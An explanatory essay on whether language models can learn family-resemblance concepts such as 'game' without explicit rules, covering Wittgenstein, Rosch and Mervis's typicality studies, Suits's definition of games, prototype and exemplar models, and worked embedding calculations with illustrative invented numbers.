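# Whether language models can learn family-resemblance concepts from text without explicit rules

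## Family-resemblance concepts and what tacit understanding of one would be

The instances of a family-resemblance concept overlap in many respects, but there is no feature that all of them share and nothing else has. "Game" is the standard example. English speakers easily recognize chess, tennis and patience as games, yet it is hard to name such a feature for games. A long tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that every usable concept has a definition: a set of conditions that each instance must meet (necessary conditions) and that together are enough to make something an instance (sufficient conditions). If the tradition is wrong about "game", people who use the word well must be relying on something other than a definition. The question of what competent use of a word relies on also arises for language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, because they pick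 up words from text and nobody gives them a rule for what counts as a game.

### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the idea of family resemblance famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §65, an imagined critic complains that he has described many "language-games" (small, self-contained uses of language) without ever saying what is essential to language. Wittgenstein admits this. He thinks the things people call language have no one thing in common but are related to one another in many different ways, and he illustrates this with ordinary games.

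In §66, Wittgenstein goes through different kinds of game and tests the obvious candidates for a feature they all share. Board games have many affinities with each other. Card games keep some of those features, lose others and add new ones, and the same happens again with ball games. He asks whether all games are entertaining, and compares chess with noughts and crosses. Patience has only one player, so there is no competition between players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Skill and luck matter in different proportions, and skill at chess is not much like skill at tennis. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but lack most of the other features. He tells the reader "don't think, but look", because anyone convinced that one word must mark one feature will assume the feature is there.

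A reader who looks at the cases sees a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross. Wittgenstein calls these family resemblances because build, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap in the same way among members of a family. He also compares such a concept to a thread whose strength comes from the overlapping of many fibres, none of which runs the whole length. His example is "number", a word people extended to new kinds of number because of their affinity with things already called numbers.

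For example, four members of a family-resemblance concept might have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. In a looser arrangement, such as AB, BC, CD and DE, each item shares one feature with the next, but the first and last share none.

Someone might reply that the items do have something in common, namely that each has A or B or C or D. Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing with a word; one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. He is a bit quick here, because in the toy case all four items meet the condition "has at least three of A, B, C and D", and that condition excludes many things. So the lack of a shared feature does not by itself rule out a compact rule. He gives a better answer in §68. A person *can* give a concept a rigid boundary, by this kind of formula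 or any other, but speakers have not done so with "game", and the lack of a boundary never bothered them. To the worry that such a use would be unregulated, he replies that tennis has no rule about how high or how hard a player may hit the ball, yet it is still a game with rules.

Wittgenstein argues that a concept like this is usable despite its "blurred edges". The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to a region and held that a region without clear boundaries is no region at all. Wittgenstein replies that "Stay roughly here", said with a wave of the hand in a city square, is a usable instruction, and that an out-of-focus photograph is still a picture of a person, and sometimes exactly the picture one needs. A sharp boundary may serve a special purpose, as when someone defines one pace as 75 cm, but people could measure in paces well enough before that definition.

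In §69, Wittgenstein says that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and perhaps adding, "This and similar things are called 'games'." The learner is meant to go on and use the examples in a particular way. In §71, he denies that this is a second-best explanation, given because the teacher senses a common feature but cannot put it into words. There need not be any such feature. In §72, he contrasts this with a lesson that does work by finding what is common, in which a teacher shows several multicoloured pictures and says that the colour in all of them is yellow ochre. The learner can then look for the shared colour and point to it.

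Wittgenstein suggests in §75 that the explanations a person could give of what a game is completely express his knowledge of it. He could describe games of various kinds, show how to construct others by analogy, and say that this or that would hardly count as a game. The alternative Wittgenstein considers is that the knowledge amounts to an unformulated definition, which the person would recognise as his own if somebody wrote it down. He adds in §76 that if somebody else drew a sharp line around games, he could not accept it as the line he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. In §78 he compares three things a person might know without being able to say them: the height of Mont Blanc in metres, how the word "game" is used, and how a clarinet sounds. This would be odd for the height of Mont Blanc, but it is normal for the sound of a clarinet.

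Showing that some definitions fail does not show that every definition fails, and the philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed a definition of a game that he thought succeeded. But this matters less for the question of what speakers know, because even a definition that fits every game would leave open whether ordinary speakers had been using it all along.

### Turning the idea into an experiment

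*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested whether ordinary categories have this structure. The study used six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and twenty items from each, ranging from very good examples to very poor ones. Furniture ranged from chair to telephone, and fruit from orange to olive. Each of 400 psychology students received six items and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. For a bicycle, a student might write that it has two wheels and that people ride on it. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that plainly applied but that no student had listed.

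The lists were much as Wittgenstein would have predicted. Most attributes belonged to some members of a category and not to others. In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all twenty items, and in the other two, none was. Even the attributes common to all items were mostly useless as definitions, because an attribute like "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

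Rosch and Mervis then asked whether this overlap explains typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. They scored each item by how widely the other members shared its attributes, and compared the resulting ranking with typicality ratings from an earlier group of students. A Spearman correlation (ρ) measures the agreement between two rankings, from -1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. Rosch and Mervis also counted how many attributes the five most typical items had in common, and how many the five least typical items did.

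| Category | Family resemblance against typicality (ρ) | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These are very high correlations. The two right-hand columns suggest why definitions seem plausible. Students and audiences who heard about the experiment tended to insist that the members of a category must share many attributes, even when they could not think of one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis call this an illusion and trace it to the examples that come to mind. Somebody who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which do have a lot in common.

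In natural categories, the attributes and the typicality ratings both exist before the experiment, so a correlation between them cannot show which gives rise to the other. Rosch and Mervis therefore also built artificial categories from strings of letters, where they could control the overlap. Students learned strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category more easily, identified them faster, and rated them as better examples. Overlap with a rival category had the opposite effect. Among strings with equal family resemblance to their own category, students averaged 7.1 errors on those that overlapped little with the rival category and 12.6 on those that overlapped a lot.

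Rosch and Mervis insist that family resemblance, as they measure it, describes how a category is structured, not how people think when they use it. A person might arrive at the same typicality ratings by comparing items with an average case, by recalling particular instances, or in some other way. When they repeated the study with pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, they found many attributes common to all the members of each category, yet typicality still followed family resemblance, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. A gradient of typicality therefore appears whether or not all the members share features, so finding one is not evidence that the concept lacks a definition.

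### Typicality and graded membership

Typicality is easy to confuse with graded membership, which is belonging to a category to a degree. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* illustrates the difference with robins and penguins. People judge a robin the more typical bird, but they know that a penguin is fully a bird. Typicality also depends on more than how often people encounter a thing. The chapter gives the example of rugs and tables, which its author sees every day, though only the table is a typical piece of furniture.

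Rosch and Mervis used a rating scale that does not separate typicality from membership. In the picture study, they told students to give a 7, the worst score, to an item that fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", and the ratings for the word lists came from very similar instructions. We therefore cannot tell from telephone's position at the bottom of the furniture list whether students considered it a poor example of furniture or not furniture at all.

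Finding out what people count as a member of a category requires asking them about membership directly, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did in *Natural categories* (1978). They had thirty college students judge, in two separate sessions, whether the first item in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, belonged to the second. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on highly typical members (chair as furniture) and unrelated items (cucumber as furniture). On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Bookends are a borderline case of furniture in the sense that competent speakers disagree or waver about them.

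McCloskey and Glucksberg conclude that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear line between members and non-members. We would expect people to waver over membership if, as Wittgenstein says, nobody has drawn the boundary, but their wavering does not quite establish that he is right. A student who drew a sharp line in a slightly different place each week would waver in the same way, as would one who applied a definition containing a vague word. For example, if "furniture" meant "large movable objects that equip a room", people would waver over bookends because they would be unsure whether bookends count as large.

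### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict missing or next words in text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the most likely next word by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. More precisely, models predict tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, to improve the predictions. A chatbot writes an essay by making such predictions over and over. Current models use an architecture called the transformer, which includes an attention mechanism. Through it, the network learns which earlier words to draw on when it processes a given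 word, so text from much earlier in a passage can affect the prediction.

Training adjusts the network's weights on sentences containing the word "game", which may be about chess openings, football injuries or children's parties. Some of the sentences may well come from dictionary entries or commentaries on Wittgenstein. "Without explicit rules" therefore means that nobody supplies a rule for "game" and requires the network to apply it, not that the text contains no definitions. Because the training text may include Wittgenstein's passage about board games and card games, a model's ability to recite it is very weak evidence that the model has the competence the passage is about.

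### Three grades of knowing a rule

If a model's answers about games match people's, we still have to work out what we would be justified in saying it knows. The philosopher Martin Davies set out a useful three-grade scale for this in 1990, and Budding has since applied it to language models.

The weakest is mere conformity, which requires only that a system's outputs are the ones the rule prescribes, however they are produced. Budding gives the example of a network that correctly classifies pictures of cats and dogs. Its record on ordinary pictures fits the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but it fits a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. A picture of an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate these two rules, but countless others would still fit everything so far, a difficulty that philosophers discuss as the problem of rule-following.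 In any case, the rule would only describe the network's behaviour, without explaining what produces it.

In explicit representation, at the other end of the scale, the system stores the rule itself and consults it when a case comes up. Budding's example is Cyc, a symbolic AI system whose builders gave it a large base of written facts and rules. When someone asks a question-answering system of this sort for the capital of France, it returns "Paris" because it has looked up a statement that says so. Neural networks, by contrast, have no separate store of rules to consult, and their individual weights do not generally correspond to individual rules.

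Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system has no stored statement of the rule, but it has an internal structure that the rule correctly describes and that causes the behaviour. An observer has to do considerable interpretive work to find this structure. Budding's example is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located what appeared to be a language model's representation of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the location to Berlin. The model then answered related prompts to match, and placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. If it had memorised a separate reply to each question, one edit should not have changed the other replies.

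Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense. Budding argues that current language models can meet his conditions, and calls the evidence that some do convincing but preliminary. She also notes that the word "knowledge" is disputed here. A speaker may tacitly follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and some philosophers would not call that knowing.

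This scale fits family-resemblance concepts imperfectly. Davies's grades are grades of knowing a *rule*, and tacit knowledge of a rule looks rather like the unformulated definition that Wittgenstein warned against in §75. One way to improve the fit is to allow more than one kind of internal structure. The structure might encode a definition, which would be a hidden rule, or it might register how similar a new item is to familiar ones, with no threshold at which membership begins. Both would guide judgement systematically without any statement of a rule, so both would count as tacit knowledge in the broad sense, but "game" would have a definition for the model only if the structure encoded one.

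### Tests of competence

The material above suggests six tests of whether a system has a concept like "game" or "furniture". Each is better than asking for a definition, because people who plainly have the concept fail that test.

The most basic ability is sorting clear cases, such as counting a chair as furniture but not a cucumber. A system that cannot do this does not have the concept, but success proves very little, because clear cases do not distinguish between the rival accounts. The five most typical vehicles in the study by Rosch and Mervis had 36 attributes in common. A learner could treat nearly any one of those as a definition and get all five right. It could also have memorised a list or relied on an irrelevant feature. Budding recalls an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because every horse picture in its training data carried a watermark. The test pictures came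 from the same collection, so the fault did not show in the scores.

To grade typicality, the system should also rank chair above rug and rug above telephone as examples of furniture, roughly as people do. The Spearman correlation measures how closely its ranking matches theirs. A high correlation shows that the system is sensitive to the category's structure, but not whether a definition underlies that structure, because typicality gradients also appear in categories whose members have plenty in common.

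The system's answers should also vary where people's do. A system that classes bookends as furniture every time has a boundary where speakers have none. But a system whose answers vary for chairs as well is merely unreliable. The students in *Natural categories* were consistent about clear members and clear non-members but inconsistent about the cases in between, and a model would have to match this whole pattern.

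People also extend these concepts to new cases, as when they applied "number" to things that nobody had called numbers before. Wittgenstein counts the ability to construct new games by analogy with old ones as part of knowing what a game is. A memorised list of examples is not enough for this. Testing a language model on new cases is hard to do well, because the cases must be ones that its training text did not already discuss.

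Which members of a concept are relevant also depends on context. In a note beside §70, Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game, that he teaches them to gamble with dice, and that the other person protests, "I didn't mean that sort of game". The protest is fair even if the speaker had never thought of dice. Dice games are games, but a competent listener knows not to teach one here. A fixed list or ranking of games would not help the listener see this.

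These five tests all measure behaviour, so a system could in principle pass them with unrelated tricks, one for each kind of question. The sixth test is whether the system has internal structure that causes its judgements, which is what separates tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, from mere conformity. This test requires finding the structure inside the model that seems to represent the concept "game", altering it, and checking whether the verdicts on chess, patience and a newly invented game all change together.

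## Definitions, prototypes and remembered examples: three accounts of one concept

A person or network that is good at telling which activities are games might be applying a definition, comparing each activity with a summary of games in general, or comparing it with particular games encountered before. Psychologists call the second explanation the prototype account and the third the exemplar account.

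### Suits's definition of playing a game

*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) uses the concept of a bachelor to illustrate the classical theory, which holds that most concepts have definitions. Someone is a bachelor if, and only if, he is unmarried, male and an adult. Wittgenstein thought "game" had no such definition. Bernard Suits disagreed and defended a definition of game-playing in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Juul, in *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game*, recalls Suits's jibe that Wittgenstein looked at games but "saw very little" because he had already decided that they were indefinable.

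In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) reaches his definition by proposing simpler ones and looking for counterexamples. He first considers the idea that players deliberately choose inefficient means, as when a golfer uses a club to get a ball into a hole from several hundred yards away. But the golfer's goal is to get it there in as few strokes as possible, and he pursues that goal as efficiently as he can. Suits next considers whether games are activities whose rules are inseparable from their goals, since a golfer who lies about his score may receive the trophy but has not won. This definition is too broad, because a man who tries to stop a murder but refuses to kill the murderer also wants to reach his goal only within a rule, and he is not playing a game. Adding that the rules of a game must always give way to something more important does not fix the definition. A racing driver who runs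 over a child because swerving off the track would disqualify him is a monster, but he is still playing.

Suits concludes that playing a game depends on why a person accepts its restrictions. Suits (1973) gives the definition in *The Elements of Sport*, and *The Grasshopper* later repeats it in the same form. The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The player uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Finally, the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. He claims these conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. His short version, which he admits is only roughly accurate,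 is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The lusory attitude excludes cases where people accept a restriction for some reason other than the sake of the activity. The man who refuses to kill accepts his rule on moral grounds, and countries that hold back from using nuclear weapons do so because of the consequences, so neither is playing.

Patience, one of Wittgenstein's awkward cases, fits Suits's definition well. The goal is to have the cards in order, and the quickest way would be to pick up the pack and sort it. The rules forbid that, and the player accepts them because otherwise there would be nothing to play. The definition does not require an opponent. Suits says that games of pure chance, such as a hand of poker in which the players simply turn over their cards, only "almost conform" to his definition. The same is presumably true of a version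 of patience in which the order of the pack settles everything.

Chess is a harder case for Suits. Its players have the right attitude, since, as a defender of Suits remarks in the New Statesman (2019), they do not wish they could move their rooks diagonally. But the goal is hard to describe without mentioning the game, because checkmate is a position in which the king cannot escape by any move that the rules allow. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position* endorses the objection that chess has no pre-lusory goal. Suits's account of bridge suggests a reply. He describes the goal of bridge as having a certain number of tricks piled up on the table, whether or not anybody got them by playing bridge. Somebody could likewise set up a mating position by hand. But only the rules of chess make that arrangement of pieces more interesting than any other, so the reply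 works only if a goal may get its significance from the game.

Ring-a-ring-a-roses, in which small children dance in a circle, sing and fall down, seems to contain no obstacle. Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, a hostile review of *The Grasshopper*, quotes Suits calling such activities "pastimes and not games at all" and "simply a kind of dance". Eichberg complains that Suits modelled his definition on modern competitive sport and then faulted children's activities for not resembling it. Ordinary usage supports Eichberg. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position* points out that dictionaries list ring-a-ring-a-roses as a "singing game". The same paper lists activities, such as running races and competitive swimming, that arguably meet Suits's conditions but that its authors would not call games. *On the Concept of a Game* also argues that the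 conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

Defenders of Suits can accept much of this. The New Statesman article concedes that his analysis does not exactly fit the English word "game", but holds that it uncovers a basic unity that people may be dimly aware of. In *Against Family Resemblance*, McGinn goes further and thinks Suits has refuted Wittgenstein. In earlier work, McGinn argued that Suits was seeking the essence of games, not common usage. His critics answer that whether games have an essence is the question in dispute.

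Suits's definition implies that speakers are wrong to call ring-a-ring-a-roses a game, so it cannot fully describe the knowledge that guides their use of the word. It might still guide them for most games. The effort Suits needed to find it does not rule this out, since people follow rules of grammar that linguists struggle to state. The feeling of recognition that the definition produces is only weak evidence that people were already using it, because a good summary of the games they know would produce the same feeling either way.

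The dispute over whether rules play any part in playing catch shows how hard it is to settle such a question from behaviour, since both sides agree about how people play. The critics of Suits argue that catch has no rules. Nobody can cheat at it, and a parent whose child holds on to the ball says "throw it back" without citing a rule. A reviewer of their paper suggested that the name already expresses the rules, which are to throw so that the other person can catch and to try to catch what comes. The critics reply that these are generalisations somebody made up afterwards about what the players were already doing.

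### Rules written by hand

Suits's definition would be an explicit rule in a system like Cyc, which uses stored facts and rules. An engineer could enter its four conditions and facts about each activity, and the system could infer from those facts whether the conditions hold.

This would be easy for golf, but for a child throwing a ball at a wall, the engineer would have to decide whether the child has accepted any rules. If the system rejected this case and the engineer wanted to include it, he would write an exception for solitary activities with a ball. That exception would also admit a tennis professional testing rackets, so he would have to write an exception to the exception. With this approach, anyone can see why the system gave its answer, but somebody has to foresee the cases.

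Alberts (2020) reports in *Not cheating on the Turing Test* that early AI research ran into this difficulty generally. Rules and exceptions took a long time to write by hand and failed on tasks that people find simple, and from the 1990s researchers turned increasingly to methods that infer patterns from examples. This counts against writing the rules by hand, but it does not show that there are no rules, because a network might learn from examples a rule that no engineer had managed to state.

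### Scoring games by what they share

Rosch and Mervis's measure of family resemblance requires no definition of the category. They weighted each attribute by the number of category members that had it, then added up the weights of an item's attributes to get its score. The following illustration applies their method to five games, using invented features and invented judgements about which game has which. Some of these judgements are debatable, such as the one that chess is not amusing.

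Amusement belongs to four of the five games, so it has a weight of 4. Winning, skill and movement each belong to three, competition to two, and luck to one. Chess therefore scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

| Activity | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | competition, winning, skill, amusement, movement | 15 |
| Throwing a ball at a wall | skill, amusement, movement | 10 |
| Chess | competition, winning, skill | 8 |
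| Patience | winning, luck, amusement | 8 |
| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | amusement, movement | 7 |
| War (not a game) | competition, winning, skill, movement | 11 |

No feature is common to all five games, but the scores give a plausible order, with tennis at the top and ring-a-ring-a-roses at the bottom. However, war scores 11, higher than every game except tennis. More generally, almost everything resembles a game in some respect. McGinn jokes that a concept covering whatever looks like someone who looks like Winston Churchill would include some dogs and clouds.

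Simple rules do no better on these cases. "A game is something you can win" leaves out the ball and the dance, and includes war. "A game is amusing" leaves out chess. "A game has at least three of the six features" leaves out ring-a-ring-a-roses and again includes war. A clumsier rule, "amusing, or winnable without movement", sorts all six cases correctly, but it would also count a comedy film as a game.

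The effect of contrasting categories, which Rosch and Mervis found with their letter strings, suggests how to rank war below chess. They connected the effect with cue validity, which is how often an attribute occurs in the category divided by how often it occurs in all the relevant categories together. If winning belongs to three games and one non-game, its cue validity is 3/4. War has every feature that chess has, plus movement, so adding up cue validities, or any other positive weights, would rank it at least as high as chess. War can rank lower only if some features count against being a game.

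One way to do this is to subtract the number of non-games that have a feature from the number of games that have it. Suppose the contrasting category contains war, surgery, firefighting, ploughing and commuting. Surgery, firefighting and ploughing each involve skill and movement, and commuting involves only movement. Movement then belongs to three games and five non-games, so its corrected weight is -2. Skill gets -1, competition and luck get 1 each, winning gets 2 and amusement gets 4. Chess now scores 2 and war 0, and every game scores above zero while no non-game does.

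The correction depends heavily on which non-games go into the comparison. Rosch and Mervis noted that broad categories like furniture have no obvious contrasting category, and the same seems true of games, which differ from work, war, art and ceremony in different ways. No choice of weights can separate a lawsuit from chess, because both have competition, winning and skill. The description needs another feature, and the natural one to add is something like Suits's lusory attitude, since litigants do not accept the rules of court in order to have a lawsuit. A similarity account can therefore include this attitude as a feature without requiring every game to have it.

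### Similarity to an average

The scores above describe how a category hangs together. The prototype account adds a claim about what a judge of games does, namely compare each item with a summary of the category. Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, give a formula for this, which they wrote for categories of images. In slightly simplified notation, the distance of an item i from the prototype is

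D(i) = Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − mₖ|

Here xᵢₖ is the item's value on feature k, mₖ is the average value of that feature in the category, and wₖ is how relevant the feature is to the category. The smaller the distance, the more typical the item. A feature's relevance depends on the category. Physical weight, for example, is decisive for "light objects" but irrelevant to colours. The prototype is an average and need not match any real member, so there is no need to decide which of two equally good examples is *the* prototype. Pino and colleagues compute the averages from typical members only, so they first need a way to identify those members.

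In the example, a feature has the value 1 if a game has it and 0 if not. The average game has 0.8 for amusement, 0.6 each for winning, skill and movement, 0.4 for competition and 0.2 for luck. If all features are equally relevant, tennis is 2.2 from this average, and chess and patience are both 3.0 from it. War is 2.8 from it, so it again ranks as more game-like than chess. Like the scores, the prototype account needs a comparison with something other than games.

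### Similarity to remembered games

*The generalized context model* (2012) describes an exemplar model that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. In this model, people store individual examples of a category in memory and classify a new object by its similarity to the stored examples. They never compute an average. The calculation has three steps, and Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains the measures of distance and similarity. The distance between a new item i and a stored example j is

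d(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

where wₖ is the attention the person gives to feature k. This version suits features that people can easily consider one at a time. For features that blend together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, the model uses straight-line distance. Distance then turns into similarity:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

The number c controls how fast similarity falls off. With c = 1, a perfect match has a similarity of 1, an item that differs by one feature has 0.37, and one that differs by three has only 0.05, so close matches count for far more than distant ones. The last step adds up the item's similarities to all stored games, G(i), and to all stored non-games, N(i). The probability that the person calls the item a game is

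P(game) = G(i) / (G(i) + N(i))

The model therefore includes the contrast with other categories from the start. Suppose someone has stored the five games and the four peaceful non-games, gives every feature an attention weight of 1, and hears about war for the first time. The model gives a probability of 0.64 that this person calls war a game. Once the person has stored war as a non-game, the probability falls to 0.36. The table compares the model's results after this change with the earlier corrected scores.

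| Activity | Corrected score | Probability of "game" in the exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 7 | 0.96 |
| Tennis | 4 | 0.71 |
| Chess | 2 | 0.69 |
| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | 2 | 0.65 |
| Throwing a ball at a wall | 1 | 0.54 |
| War | 0 | 0.36 |

Patience comes first because it shares very little with the non-games, so almost nothing in the model counts against calling it a game. But typicality depends only on similarity to the games, and by that measure patience comes last of the five, with a total of 1.10 against 1.54 for throwing a ball at a wall. In this small example, patience is rather like the penguin, an atypical member whose membership is not in doubt.

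People often do well on a category's central pattern even if they have never seen it. Nosofsky and Johansen show that this does not require a stored average. The central pattern is similar to many stored examples at once, whereas each example may be very similar only to itself, so the similarities add up in favour of the central pattern. Nosofsky and Johansen also stress that similarity changes with attention. Someone looking for a game to teach small children will attend to different features from someone organising a tournament, so the same stored games will lead to different judgements.

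*Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) compared the two accounts of natural concepts using typicality ratings for twelve broad categories. Both models came from Nosofsky's framework, which makes the comparison fairly clean, and the exemplar model did better on both average and individual participants' ratings. However, the "examples" in such a study are the kinds of thing that make up a broad category, as chairs and tables make up furniture, rather than single objects, and each kind could itself have a prototype. The result favours a concept of furniture built from its members over one built from a single average, but it leaves open how people represent chairs.

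### Typical odd numbers

Rosch and Mervis found typicality gradients even in categories whose members share many attributes. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, looked for such gradients in concepts that clearly have definitions. They used odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by two, so by this definition all odd numbers are equally odd.

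In the first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and they gave graded ratings for both the well-defined categories and the others. In the second, people were quicker to verify that an item belonged to its category when it was a better example, again in both sorts of category. Psychologists had treated both effects as signs of family-resemblance structure.

The third experiment tested whether the earlier participants had misunderstood what an odd number is. New participants first judged whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that "odd number" and similar categories were well defined, but then graded the examples anyway.

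To account for these results, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have a definition at its core and a separate procedure that uses typical features to identify instances quickly. Laurence and Margolis draw a related distinction between what makes something an instance and how people judge that it is one. Neither typicality ratings nor response times can therefore show whether fruit or games have definitions. Asking about membership is more informative, because participants who were asked about it treated the well-defined categories as all-or-nothing.

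### Is a weighted sum a rule?

The corrected scores turn similarity into a rule that anyone could write down and follow: add 4 points for amusement, 2 for winning and 1 each for competition and luck, subtract 1 for skill and 2 for movement, and call the activity a game if the total is above zero. All five games have a total above zero and none of the non-games does, so for these ten cases the rule is a definition with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

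With yes-or-no features, the prototype account also becomes a rule that adds fixed amounts and checks the total against a threshold. The account compares an item's distance from the average game with its distance from the average non-game, and the presence of a given feature always changes the distance from a given average by the same amount.

Exemplar models are more flexible than a weighted sum, but they often behave similarly. In the table above, they never rank two activities in the opposite order to the weighted sum. Maddox and Ashby (1993), in *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, compared an exemplar model with a decision bound model, which assumes that people divide the space of possible items with a boundary. When the best boundary was a straight line, which is equivalent to a weighted sum with a threshold, the two models accounted for human participants'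 answers about equally well. An exemplar model can also mimic the simplest rules. If all its attention weight is on whether a number leaves a remainder when divided by two, and c is large, it will sort odd from even almost perfectly.

Whether a system uses a rule or similarity is therefore a poor question if the only test is whether some formula fits its verdicts. A fit shows only that the verdicts conform to the formula, not that the system uses it. But there are still several real differences between using a rule and judging by similarity.

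A bachelor must meet all three conditions in the definition, so a married man does not qualify however well he meets the other two. In a weighted sum, features can compensate for one another, so chess can count as a game without being amusing because it involves competition and winning. A concept with a weighted-sum condition can therefore still be a family-resemblance concept.

Systems can also arrive at the total in different ways. A clerk who consults the card uses an explicit rule. A single artificial neuron can compute the same sum from the strengths of its connections, without storing a statement of the rule. If those connections cause the verdicts, this is tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Someone who compares each activity with remembered games may give the same answers as the clerk without having weights for the features of games.

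The recipe on the card has a sharp cutoff at zero, so a clerk who applies it without error will always give the same answer for the same activity. The exemplar model gives a probability instead. Its 0.54 for throwing a ball at a wall means that a person would call it a game on some occasions and not on others, which is closer to how people treat borderline cases.

Methods that agree on familiar cases can disagree on new ones. A running race, for example, might have competition, winning and movement but require no particular skill. On the card it scores 1, the same as throwing a ball at a wall, and counts as a game. In the exemplar model its closest match is war, and the probability that it is a game is only 0.35, down from 0.56 before the person stored war as a non-game. One remembered counterexample has changed the verdict on a similar activity, whereas the clerk's verdict stays the same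 until somebody rewrites the card.

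## How predicting words can produce a graded category

In the similarity calculations for games, people chose features, such as winning and amusement, and judged which activities have them. A language model gets no such list. The usual explanation of how a model can learn meanings without one is the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Someone who reads "they played mancala after supper and she won twice" will guess that mancala is a game, even if the word is new to them. If the hypothesis is right, the words around "chess" can provide much of the information that a list of the game's features would.

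### From counts to similarities

Suppose a small body of text yields 10,000 word-context pairs, and chess, tennis, patience and war each occur in 100 of them. The table gives invented counts for five of the contexts. The numbers in brackets measure how strongly each word goes with each context.

| | play ___ | win at ___ | ___ for fun | die in ___ | run out of ___ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 32 (4) | 8 (3) | 4 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
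| Tennis | 32 (4) | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Patience | 16 (3) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 0 (0) | 16 (4) |
| War | 2 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (0) | 16 (4) | 0 (0) |
| All words | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because a common context will occur often with almost any word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

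PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Chess accounts for 1% of the pairs and "play ___" for 2%, so by chance they would occur together in 2 of the 10,000. They occur together in 32, which is 16 times as often. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the PMI is 4, and each additional point means a doubling of the ratio.

A pair of words that never occur together has a PMI of minus infinity, which is awkward to calculate with. A common remedy, used in the table, is to replace every negative value with zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) see some sense in this, because people easily associate "snow" with "Canada" but find it much harder to name words that don't go with "Canada", such as "desert".

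Each word now has a row of five numbers, which is a simple embedding. The usual way to compare two rows is their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. For chess and tennis, it is (16 + 9 + 6) / (√29 · √34), or about 0.99.

| | Chess | Tennis | Patience | War |
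|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Tennis | 0.99 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Patience | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.08 |
| War | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1 |

The counts don't label any of these words as a game, yet the three games are closer to one another than to war. If we average the rows of the three games and compare each word with the average, tennis scores 0.97, chess 0.95, patience 0.83 and war 0.20. So the counts produce a gradient, with no point that marks where games stop. Comparing words with an average is the prototype account's method, but the same rows could serve as the stored examples in an exemplar model, so the embeddings aren't evidence for one account over the other.

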